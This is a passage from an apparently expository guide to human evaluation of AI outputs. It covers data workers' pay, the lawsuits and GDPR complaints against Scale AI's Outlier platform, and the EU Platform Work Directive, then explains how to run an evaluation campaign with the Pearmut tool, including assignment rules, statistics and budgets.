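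Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for this time. For someone working the median hours at the median wage of $15 an hour, three unpaid hours a week would lower effective pay to $13.59 an hour, and eight would lower it to $11.76. These figures are illustrative, because the respondents who earn the median wage may not be the ones who wait. Of the 22 respondents who had calculated their pay with waiting time included, 73% believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period.

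Unpaid training and tests add to the gap. Training was unpaid for 56% of contractors and 10% of full-time employees, and qualification tests were unpaid for 53% of all respondents. One worker with experience of Outlier and other platforms said that a candidate can pass an unpaid test and still get no work.

The survey can't show how common these conditions are in the industry. The organisers, TechEquity and AWU-CWA, recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances had more reason to take part. They also had a political aim, stating on the survey form (*AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*) that they want to inform policy and support organisations that build worker power. Some of the published figures conflict, with contractors making up 23% of respondents in one place and 19% in another. The survey is still good evidence that these practices exist at several large vendors,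 and the detailed accounts of how people lose paid time are harder to dismiss than the percentages.

Many respondents said they stay because they value working from home on their own schedule, and 34% reported a disability. For someone who can't commute, a poorly paid remote job may be the best one available, which is one reason vendors can fill them at these rates.

### Advertised pay and earned pay

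Hourly figures for this work differ enormously, partly because they measure different things.

| Work | Hourly figure | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing toxic text for OpenAI in Kenya | from $1.32 | Lowest reported take-home pay |
| Mechanical Turk | $1.77 | Estimated median |
| US data workers, 2025 | $15 | Median reported by respondents |
| Outlier | $25–40 | Recruiters' promise, according to a lawsuit |

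The Kenyan figure comes from a Time investigation described in Stanford Social Innovation Review, and the Mechanical Turk estimate comes from a letter cited by UCLA Anderson Review. Neither figure describes current pay, because the Kenyan work predates ChatGPT's release and Mechanical Turk has closed. ICCR's *Exploitation of data workers* reports that many platform workers in poorer countries earn as little as $2 an hour when their unpaid work is included. AFP reports that pay is usually much higher in America and Europe, and that newer models need judges with more specialised knowledge.

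Adverts for those specialists are a poor guide to what they will earn. A rate of $40 an hour covers only the hours the platform accepts as paid, and experts may wait days for a project. The platform may also stop treating them as experts. A worker with a PhD told the union researchers that the vendor had recruited biologists for their expertise, then gave them the same tasks as people without advanced degrees. To compare two offers, an evaluator needs to know the usual number of paid hours a week, the time limit per task and the share of submissions rejected. A company that buys evaluations from a vendor should ask for the same figures, since the hourly price it pays doesn't show how much the evaluator receives.

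Evaluators have limited power to negotiate, since large technology companies use several vendors at once and can move work between them. According to Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive*, Google ended its contract with the vendor Appen after US workers demanded a rise from $10 to $14 an hour, though the demand may not have caused the decision.

### The wage suits against Scale AI

Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, filed a class action against Scale in San Francisco in December 2024. He alleged that Scale recruited people with a promise of $25 to $40 an hour, then used software to cut or deny pay when projects exceeded their time limits, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). The suit argued that Scale had wrongly classified the workers as contractors instead of employees.

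A second worker, Rogowicz, sued within a month. She had worked on Outlier from March to June 2024 and alleged that she was paid for five hours of a typical ten-hour day, partly because reading instructions and training didn't count. According to the suit, her real wage was $15 an hour, below California's minimum of $16 at the time. A nominal rate of $30, well above the minimum, would average out to $15 if only half the hours were paid.

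California decides such cases with the "ABC test". The law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves all three of these conditions:

- The worker is free from the company's control and direction.
- The work is outside the company's usual business.
- The worker runs an independent business of the same kind.

The second condition is a serious obstacle for a vendor whose business is selling human judgments. The first is hard to meet for anyone who manages evaluators well, because detailed guidelines, hidden test items and dismissal for low scores improve the data but are also evidence of control. A court will probably notice this conflict if a company calls its evaluators independent.

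No court decided the question for Scale. The company denied liability but agreed to settle for $12.5 million, and the San Francisco court gave the settlement preliminary approval, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. King & Siegel is a law firm that represents employees and invites people with similar claims to call, so it has an interest in its view that the settlement reflects the strength of the workers' case. Companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial.

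The settlement covers people who worked as contributors for Scale or two related companies while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. People who did the same tasks from other places, such as Texas or Kenya, get nothing from it. Rogowicz's claims probably fall within the settlement.

In May 2025, Chloe Agape, a former worker based in New York, brought another wage suit against Scale and its staffing firm HireArt. On the same day, the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into Scale that had begun under President Biden, as Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reports. That leaves enforcement to state agencies and private suits, but doesn't establish that Scale complied with the law. Private suits over small sums are practical mainly when workers can sue together. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies,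 cites a 2024 report that one platform used by Google made workers give up the right to do so.

### Distressing content

Six Outlier workers sued Scale in January 2025, alleging psychological harm from "deeply unsettling, often traumatic" material, according to ClassAction.org's *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*. Some safety evaluations require such material, because someone has to check whether a model refuses a violent request. But workers can also be given tasks they didn't expect when they signed up. *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (Down, 2026), a Guardian investigation, found that Outlier had recruited experts in fields such as medicine and physics, while its paid tasks included transcribing pornographic soundtracks.

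In the union survey, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or change projects, but 11% said they would lose their job if they refused. Workers who refuse can also lose work without being dismissed. A Telus worker who described videos of people dying said that opting out might leave no tasks.

| Support from the employer | Share of respondents |
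|---|---|
| No mental health support | 62% |
| Online therapy | 22% |
| Paid "wellness time" | 11% |
| A time limit on sensitive work | 1% |

Piece rates make this worse, because an evaluator who stops to recover stops earning. A fair arrangement would include a description of the material before people accept the job, paid breaks, the right to skip an item without harming their record, and enough ordinary work to offer as an alternative. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who took part in the survey, proposed limiting such roles to six months to a year and then transferring people at equal pay. A vendor that hires people project by project would find that hard to promise.

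### Tracking and identity checks on Outlier

Scale's newest legal dispute concerns what Outlier records about its workers. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains that Scale has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead. The four regulators could reach different conclusions.

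The complaints allege that Outlier's pages contain trackers that send data to other companies while people work, that the platform forces workers through repeated face and identity checks, and that Scale ignored requests from workers to see their data. The group noyb says in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* that the surveillance "clearly violates" workers' rights. No regulator has yet ruled on that claim.

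The tracking allegation rests on technical evidence that a regulator can check. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the Dutch complaint relies on a recording of one worker's network traffic from 22 May 2026, which shows connections to services associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics companies. The French complaint alleges that one of these, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and typing. The filings mention as many as 19 trackers. The recording can show that trackers ran during one worker's session, but not what they collected from all of the more than 900,000 workers noyb says the platform has.

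Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent. It said it uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential projects and pay people accurately. It also said it doesn't sell contributors' personal data.

Some of these purposes are clearly legitimate. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training, including Outlier accounts, and a client who pays for a French physicist doesn't want a stranger using that person's login. Identity checks address this problem. It is much less clear why fraud prevention would require a connection to LinkedIn. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" Meta, which owns Facebook, holds 49% of Scale.

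*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises Outlier's notice of 19 August 2026 about a separate tool that captures workers' screens. On monitored projects, the tool takes a capture about once a minute. The images can include other tabs, notifications and personal messages. Scale deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. Automated detections can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture.

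Contributors start the tool themselves, but those who refuse can't do paid work on projects that require it. Under European law, consent is valid only if people give it freely, which is difficult when refusing means losing work. Scale apparently recognises this, since the notice relies on the company's "legitimate interests" instead of consent. On that basis, Scale must show that the monitoring is necessary and that workers' rights don't outweigh its interests. Relying on legitimate interests also makes Scale's public emphasis on consent less useful in defending the screenshots, though the company may rely on consent for other tools.

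### The EU Platform Work Directive

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, and it applies to platforms outside the EU if the person works inside it. Under those national laws, a person must be presumed an employee if the facts indicate that a platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. California's ABC test similarly starts by presuming employment, but each EU country keeps its own definition of employment.

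Its rules on automated management matter more for evaluators, because most of them protect self-employed people too. A platform must:

- explain in writing which automated systems monitor people or make decisions about them, what data the systems use and which factors count most;
- have a human being take any decision to suspend or close an account;
- review the effects of its automated systems at least every two years.

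Platforms also may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while people are neither working nor offering to work. Taking a screenshot every minute is risky under these rules because it can capture an open private message. A tool that records only the task window would avoid most of this risk. The directive forbids identifying a worker by searching a database of many people's faces, but it allows a platform to compare a selfie with a picture the same person supplied earlier, if other law permits it.

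A directive is addressed to governments, so a worker generally can't use it against a private company until national law gives it effect. Protection still depends on the country. Spain introduced a presumption of employment in 2021, but it applies to delivery couriers and doesn't cover someone who rates chatbot answers at home. Belgium adopted a broader presumption for platform workers in 2022, and Portugal did so in 2023.

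### Contesting a rejection

The directive also requires platforms to give written reasons for refusing payment or suspending an account, at the latest when the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. The GDPR already lets people contest fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, but it sets no such timetable for explaining a rejected task. US federal law gives contractors no comparable right.

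In the union survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. A former Outlier worker reported getting what looked like an automated reply to an appeal and spending three months without work, until a manager who knew them had the account restored. Another Outlier worker, an expert in business, said a reviewer without that expertise had marked down a response. Managers advised this worker to raise their average with more good work instead of pursuing the appeal.

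That advice leaves the reviewer's mistake in the data, though it may make sense for a busy manager. A successful appeal corrects the item as well as the evaluator's pay, and several appeals about one rule suggest that the guidelines are unclear. Only 14% of the survey's respondents found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear.

Giving evaluators reasons conflicts with keeping quality checks secret. An evaluator who learns which answer was wrong also learns which item was the test, and OpenAI's reviewers may not tell contractors what made them suspect AI use. For honeypots, the team can manage this conflict by showing the evaluator the item, the expected answer and the rule behind it, then retiring the item. This uses up one honeypot per dispute and can reveal that the expected answer was wrong. Suspicions based on writing style are harder to explain, which is a reason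 not to withhold pay because of them.

Paying for rejected work often costs less than reviewing it to decide who deserves payment. If the tenancy company rejects 5% of 10,000 judgments at $1.50 each, it saves $750. If a $40-an-hour employee spends five minutes reviewing each of those 500 rejections, the reviews cost about $1,670. The company could instead pay for all 500, leave the bad judgments out of its results, and stop offering work to people who repeatedly fail fair checks.

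## Running a campaign: software, assignment, monitoring and cost

Once a team has its guidelines, quiz and pay rates, it still has to assign the right items to each evaluator and collect the judgments. Pearmut, the open-source program by Zouhar and Kocmi that WMT chose for its 2026 campaign, does this for translation evaluation. It is a good example of how the parts of an evaluation fit together, because one text file controls most of them.

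### From campaign file to completion code

The organiser installs Pearmut, loads a campaign file and starts the server, using one command for each step. Pearmut also accepts texts other than translations, so the company in the tenancy example could fill in the file like this:

| Part of the file | Tenancy example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign ID | tenancy_1 | Keeps campaigns apart |
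| Protocol | Error marks, then a score | What evaluators record |
| Assignment | Fixed in advance | Who judges which items |
| Users | 12 | Number of personal links |
| Source | A tenant's question about a deposit | The text that evaluators read first |
| Outputs | One answer from each model | What they judge, in random order by default |
| Validation | The answer with the wrong deadline must score below 40 | Turns the item into a test |

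Each evaluator gets a personal link and needs no password. The link contains a random code too long to guess, but anyone who obtains the link can open it, so it can't replace an identity check. For confidential material, Zouhar and Kocmi recommend an internal network or a separate login. The company would need one of these if its prompts came from real tenants.

The validation rule can require a score within a certain range, an error mark in a certain place, or a higher score for one output than for another. The organiser then decides what happens when an evaluator breaks the rule, using settings that Zouhar and Kocmi describe in Pearmut's documentation:

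| Type of item | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Tutorial item with a skip button | The evaluator sees a warning and can move on |
| Blocking item | The evaluator sees a warning and must try again |
| Silent check | The evaluator sees nothing, and Pearmut records the failure |

The skip button is for people who have already done the tutorial. Newcomers should get the blocking version, which makes them correct any misunderstanding before they continue. But everyone who finishes has eventually passed the blocking items, so only the silent checks measure accuracy.

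When evaluators finish, Pearmut shows them a code to enter on a crowdsourcing platform such as Prolific, which marks their work for acceptance or rejection. By default, a single failed check produces the rejection code. This is too harsh for a long campaign, so the organiser should allow a certain number or share of failures. Someone should also look at the work before refusing payment, since the code reflects only the checks.

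### Monitoring without seeing the results

While the campaign runs, a dashboard shows each evaluator's progress, working time and check results. The organiser can read finished judgments and reassign work from an evaluator who has stopped. If an evaluator has to redo an item, Pearmut keeps the earlier judgment too.

Zouhar and Kocmi hide the model ranking until the organiser clicks a button, to discourage mid-campaign decisions that could bias the results. If two models are equally good, and a team tests for a difference at the 5% level after each fifth of the data, stopping as soon as it finds one, the team will declare a false winner about 14% of the time instead of 5%. With ten tests, the figure is about 19%. A team that sees its own model losing may also be quicker to find fault with the evaluators who dislike it.

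Pearmut draws a line in its ranking between models whose averages differ significantly, according to a t-test on the items that evaluators judged for both. Having a default test makes it a little harder to try several tests and report the most flattering result.

### Three ways to assign the work

Under fixed assignment, the organiser decides beforehand which items each evaluator will judge. This can guarantee that everyone judges every model equally often, but it takes more management. The campaign can't finish until the slowest evaluator does, and if one of 12 evaluators quits halfway, about 4% of the judgments will be missing, all from the same few documents. Dividing each evaluator's list into batches that take about an hour makes it easier to pass unfinished work to someone else.

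With a shared queue, evaluators draw random items from a common pool until it is empty. Nobody waits for a slow colleague, and a dropout leaves no gap. Two people occasionally judge the same item, which wastes a little money. A larger problem is that chance determines how many outputs from each model an evaluator judges. Suppose a harsh evaluator scores everything 20 points too low and happens to judge six more outputs from model A than from model B. With 50 judgments per model, this lowers A's average by 2.4 points relative to B's, but with 1,000 the difference is only 0.12. A queue also gives the fastest people the most influence, so a limit on items per person is sensible.

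Dynamic assignment, which WMT (2026) planned for its latest campaign, uses the scores so far to decide which model people should judge next. It saves money by collecting fewer judgments of models that clearly won't win.

### What a dynamic rule does to weaker models

Epsilon-greedy is a simple dynamic rule that usually picks the current leader but sometimes picks another model, in case the early scores were misleading. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, give each model a weight, and its chance of selection is proportional to that weight:

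weight of the current leader = 1 − ε

weight of each other model = ε / number of models

Take 10 models, 1,000 judgments and an ε of 0.5, the value in their simulations. Every model first gets five judgments, to produce an initial ranking. For the other 950, the leader has a weight of 0.5 and the nine others have 0.05 each, so the leader can expect 500 judgments and each of the others 50. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margins of error are:

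| | Equal shares | One steady leader | Two models share the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of a leading model | 100 | 505 | 280 |
| Judgments of a weaker model | 100 | 55 | 55 |
| Margin for a leading model's score | ±4.9 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 |
| Margin for a weaker model's score | ±4.9 | ±6.6 | ±6.6 |
| Margin for the gap between the top two | ±6.9 | ±7.0 | ±4.1 |
| Margin for the gap between two weaker models | ±6.9 | ±9.3 | ±9.3 |

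The weaker models' margins of error grow by about a third. If one model leads steadily, it receives half of all the judgments, but the estimate of its gap to the runner-up becomes no more precise, because the runner-up receives only 55 judgments. The rule helps when two models are so close that the lead keeps switching between them, which is also when a team most needs more evidence.

If a model's first scores are too high by chance, the rule gives it many more judgments, which soon bring its average down. But a model whose first scores are too low gets few judgments, so it can stay underrated for a long time.

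Zouhar and colleagues tested several rules by replaying 37 WMT campaigns from 2023 to 2025, which averaged 15 models and 570 items. They ranked the models using only part of the scores and measured how well that ranking matched the one from all the data, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Rule | Match, with top places counting most | Match, with all places equal |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.924 | 0.892 |
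| Epsilon-greedy | 0.947 | 0.873 |
| One over rank | 0.951 | 0.885 |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.943 | 0.898 |

The one-over-rank rule picks the second-placed model half as often as the first, and the third a third as often. The upper confidence bound adds a bonus to the average of any model with few judgments, then picks the highest total. Of these three dynamic rules, only the upper confidence bound beat equal shares on both measures. Epsilon-greedy ranked the top models better than equal shares did, but put about 6.4% of all pairs in the wrong order, compared with 5.4% for equal shares.

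The simulations probably overstate how well the dynamic rules work. The "true" ranking came from the same limited set of scores, so once a rule had used nearly all of a leading model's scores, that model's average had to be close to its "true" one. The simulations also reused old scores, so they couldn't capture how evaluators would react to the outputs a dynamic rule selects. Zouhar and colleagues warn that evaluators who see more and more strong outputs may become stricter. That would favour weak models, because a larger share of their judgments comes early, before evaluators become stricter.

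The order of the texts also matters, because a model with few judgments is tested only on the first texts. When easy texts came first, the one-over-rank rule's score for the top places fell from 0.951 to 0.849, below the 0.873 for equal shares. Adjusting for each text's estimated difficulty raised the score to 0.903, but shuffling the texts is simpler and worked better.

Pearmut's t-test isn't strictly valid after dynamic assignment. Zouhar and Kocmi suggest exporting the data and correcting for the uneven sampling, for example by weighting each judgment by one divided by its chance of selection. A judgment with a 5% chance would then count ten times as much as one with a 50% chance.

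Dynamic assignment suits a company choosing one model from many candidates, but it serves developers of lower-ranked models poorly because the eighth-best model, for example, gets a less precise score. If every place in the ranking matters equally, Zouhar and colleagues' analysis supports giving each model an equal share of the evaluations.

### Pearmut and its rivals

Zouhar and Kocmi compared Pearmut with four other tools. Appraise is the program WMT used before, Factgenie is for marking errors in generated text, and Label Studio and Potato are general annotation tools. Five language-technology researchers set up a small translation evaluation in each tool, in random order, and rated the tools from 0 to 10.

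| Tool | Average time | Researchers who gave up | Ease of use | Fit for translation | Would use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearmut | 11 min | 0 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Label Studio | 19 min | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Factgenie | 20 min | 1 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Potato | 23 min | 2 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Appraise | 25 min | 2 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 4.8 |

The average times leave out the researchers who gave up, so they make the last three tools look faster than they were. Four of the five researchers were fastest with Pearmut, and the fifth was slightly faster with Label Studio.

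In a second test, ten bilingual speakers judged translations in both Pearmut and Appraise, switching after every three documents. They took 124 seconds per item in Pearmut and 145 in Appraise, with overlapping margins of error. They also preferred Pearmut, rating its clarity 8.3 out of 10 compared with 6.0 for Appraise. Their scores in both tools ranked the three sets of translations correctly, but a model had written one set to be good, one poor and one bad, so the average scores were about 30 points apart. The test therefore can't show whether Pearmut would help evaluators separate closely matched systems.

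Both groups were small, and Pearmut's own developers designed and ran the tests. They chose a translation task, which is what Pearmut was built for. The instructions also linked to each tool's web page, and Pearmut's address contains Zouhar's name, so the researchers could tell whose tool it was and may have rated it generously. Someone evaluating chatbot answers might prefer Label Studio, which scored slightly higher than Pearmut for customisation (7.8 against 7.4).

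The tools also keep changing. Zouhar and Kocmi described Potato's quality control as limited, but Potato's *quality control* documentation now covers attention checks, items with known answers, and blocking evaluators who fail. A blocked evaluator gets no more items and sees the crowdsourcing platform's failure code. Another option is Crowd_Frame, which Soprano (2023) used in *In Crowd Veritas* to run experiments on different crowdsourcing platforms.

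Server capacity is unlikely to determine which software to use for a text evaluation. Zouhar and Kocmi calculate that Pearmut could serve about 2,000 people at once from a laptop, while WMT's 2025 campaign had 158 evaluators over two months.

### A budget for 10,000 judgments

Ranking 10 translation models on 500 segments, with two evaluators per segment, would take 10,000 judgments. For comparison, the four largest sets of English texts in WMT's 2025 campaign had 332 segments in total, according to Kocmi and colleagues.

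At the speeds in the contrastive experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, the judgments would take 216 hours with one translation per screen and 149 hours with three. At an assumed $30 an hour, that is about $6,480 or $4,480. But a campaign also has to pay for everything around those judgments:

| Cost | Judgments | One per screen | Three per screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main judgments | 10,000 | $6,483 | $4,475 |
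| Pilot (30 segments, four evaluators each) | 1,200 | $778 | $537 |
| Hidden checks and repeats | 1,200 | $778 | $537 |
| Replacing the work of dropouts and careless evaluators | 1,200 | $778 | $537 |
| Third judgments where two evaluators disagree | 600 | $389 | $269 |
| Training and quiz (20 candidates, one hour each) | – | $600 | $600 |
| Platform fee (assumed to be a third of pay) | – | $3,269 | $2,318 |
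| **Total** | | **$13,075** | **$9,273** |

The full cost is about twice the cost of the main judgments, even without counting the staff who write the guidelines, answer questions and analyse the data. If 12 of the 20 candidates pass the quiz, each will work about 16 one-hour sessions at the faster speed.

Showing three translations per screen leaves room for some of the checks. Ten translations need four screens, which have space for twelve. The team can fill the two extra places with a damaged copy and an exact repeat, as long as neither appears on the same screen as its original.

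The timings are the least certain part of the budget. In Zouhar and colleagues' smaller experiment, a different group of translators took 167 seconds per segment with one translation on screen, compared with 78 in the main experiment. At 167 seconds per segment, the main judgments alone would take 465 hours and cost almost $14,000.

### The precision the money buys

A score's margin of error depends on how much the segments vary and how much the evaluators do:

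margin = 1.96 × √((S + E/k) / n)

S is the variance in true quality from segment to segment, E is the variance of one evaluator's errors, k is the number of evaluators per segment and n is the number of segments. In the contrastive experiment, when the screen showed three translations, two evaluators' scores for the same translation differed by 17 points on average. If the errors follow a bell curve, each evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of about 15 points, so E is about 15², or 225.

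The contrastive experiment's published results don't separate out S, so assume that it is also 225. Assume too that half of S comes from difficulty that affects all models equally. When two models translate the same segments, that half cancels out of the gap between them:

margin for a gap = 1.96 × √(2 × (S/2 + E/k) / n)

| Design | Judgments for 10 models | Margin for one score | Margin for a gap |
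|---|---|---|---|
| 500 segments, one evaluator each | 5,000 | ±1.9 | ±2.3 |
| 500 segments, two evaluators each | 10,000 | ±1.6 | ±1.9 |
| 1,000 segments, one evaluator each | 10,000 | ±1.3 | ±1.6 |
| 2,000 segments, two evaluators each | 40,000 | ±0.8 | ±0.9 |

Judging new segments therefore improves a ranking more than judging the same segments twice. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues prove the same for a single model's average. The team still needs some overlap to measure agreement, so a better plan for the same 10,000 judgments might be to use 900 segments and assign two evaluators to 100 of them.

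These margins are somewhat too narrow because segments from the same document resemble each other. If each document has five segments and the gaps between models correlate at 0.1 across segments of the same document, the margins grow by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.1), or 1.18, so ±1.9 becomes ±2.2.

A margin of about two points is enough to separate most of the systems in the contrastive experiment, where the best and worst were 19 points apart, but not the top two, which were 0.6 points apart. Narrowing the margin to 0.6 points would take about 4,800 segments and cost around $43,000 for the main judgments of all ten models. Even then, the test would detect a true 0.6-point gap only half the time.

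It would be cheaper to run the planned campaign first and then compare only the two leaders on 4,800 new segments, for about $8,900. The final comparison should use only the new judgments, because the leaders came out ahead in the first round partly by luck. The team might also decide that a gap of 0.6 points is too small to matter and choose the cheaper model.

### From the pilot to the last judgment

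The pilot replaces these assumptions with measurements. Four evaluators per segment give a reasonable first estimate of how much people disagree, and their working times show whether the budget is realistic. Pilot segments should be as long as the real ones, since times from short posts would badly underestimate the cost of long articles. Soprano also recommends pilot and training versions for studies where workers return for several sessions, and partial payments for those who leave early.

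If evaluators disagree about the same kind of case in the pilot, the team should rewrite the rule that covers it and leave the pilot judgments out of the results. The team should also number each version of the guidelines and store that number with every judgment made under it. Pearmut saves any extra fields in the campaign file, so the organiser can record the version there. If a rule has to change during the main work, evaluators should rejudge the earlier items the change affects, for all models. Otherwise some scores will reflect the old rule and others the new one.

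To detect drift, the team can have all 12 evaluators score the same 20 translations in the first week and again in the last. In the contrastive experiment, an evaluator's two scores for the same translation differed by 10.5 points on average. At that level of noise, the 240 pairs of scores would measure a general shift to within about 1.7 points. These repeats can come out of the budget for checks. If evaluators judge every model throughout the campaign, drift affects all the models about equally and has little effect on the ranking.

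The budget also covers third judgments for 600 of the 5,000 translations, the roughly 12% whose two scores would differ by more than 33 points given the evaluator errors assumed above. The team should decide beforehand how to combine the three scores. Scores of 40, 80 and 75 have an average of 65 but a median of 75, and someone who chooses between average and median after seeing the ranking can favour a model. If the team needs only the ranking, the money would be better spent on new segments. Third judgments are more valuable when each verdict matters, such as when a company must know whether a particular answer misstates the law.

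The simplest stopping rule is to look at the ranking only after collecting all the planned judgments. To be able to stop early, a team can plan five evenly spaced tests and require a significance level of about 1.6% at each, which keeps the overall risk of a false winner at 5%. The team can also stop once the margin of error is small enough, regardless of which model is ahead.

Money or time may still run out before the evaluation is finished. The team can put the documents in random order and have evaluators finish all ten translations of one document before they start the next. Then, whenever the work stops, every model will have scores on the same random sample of documents.
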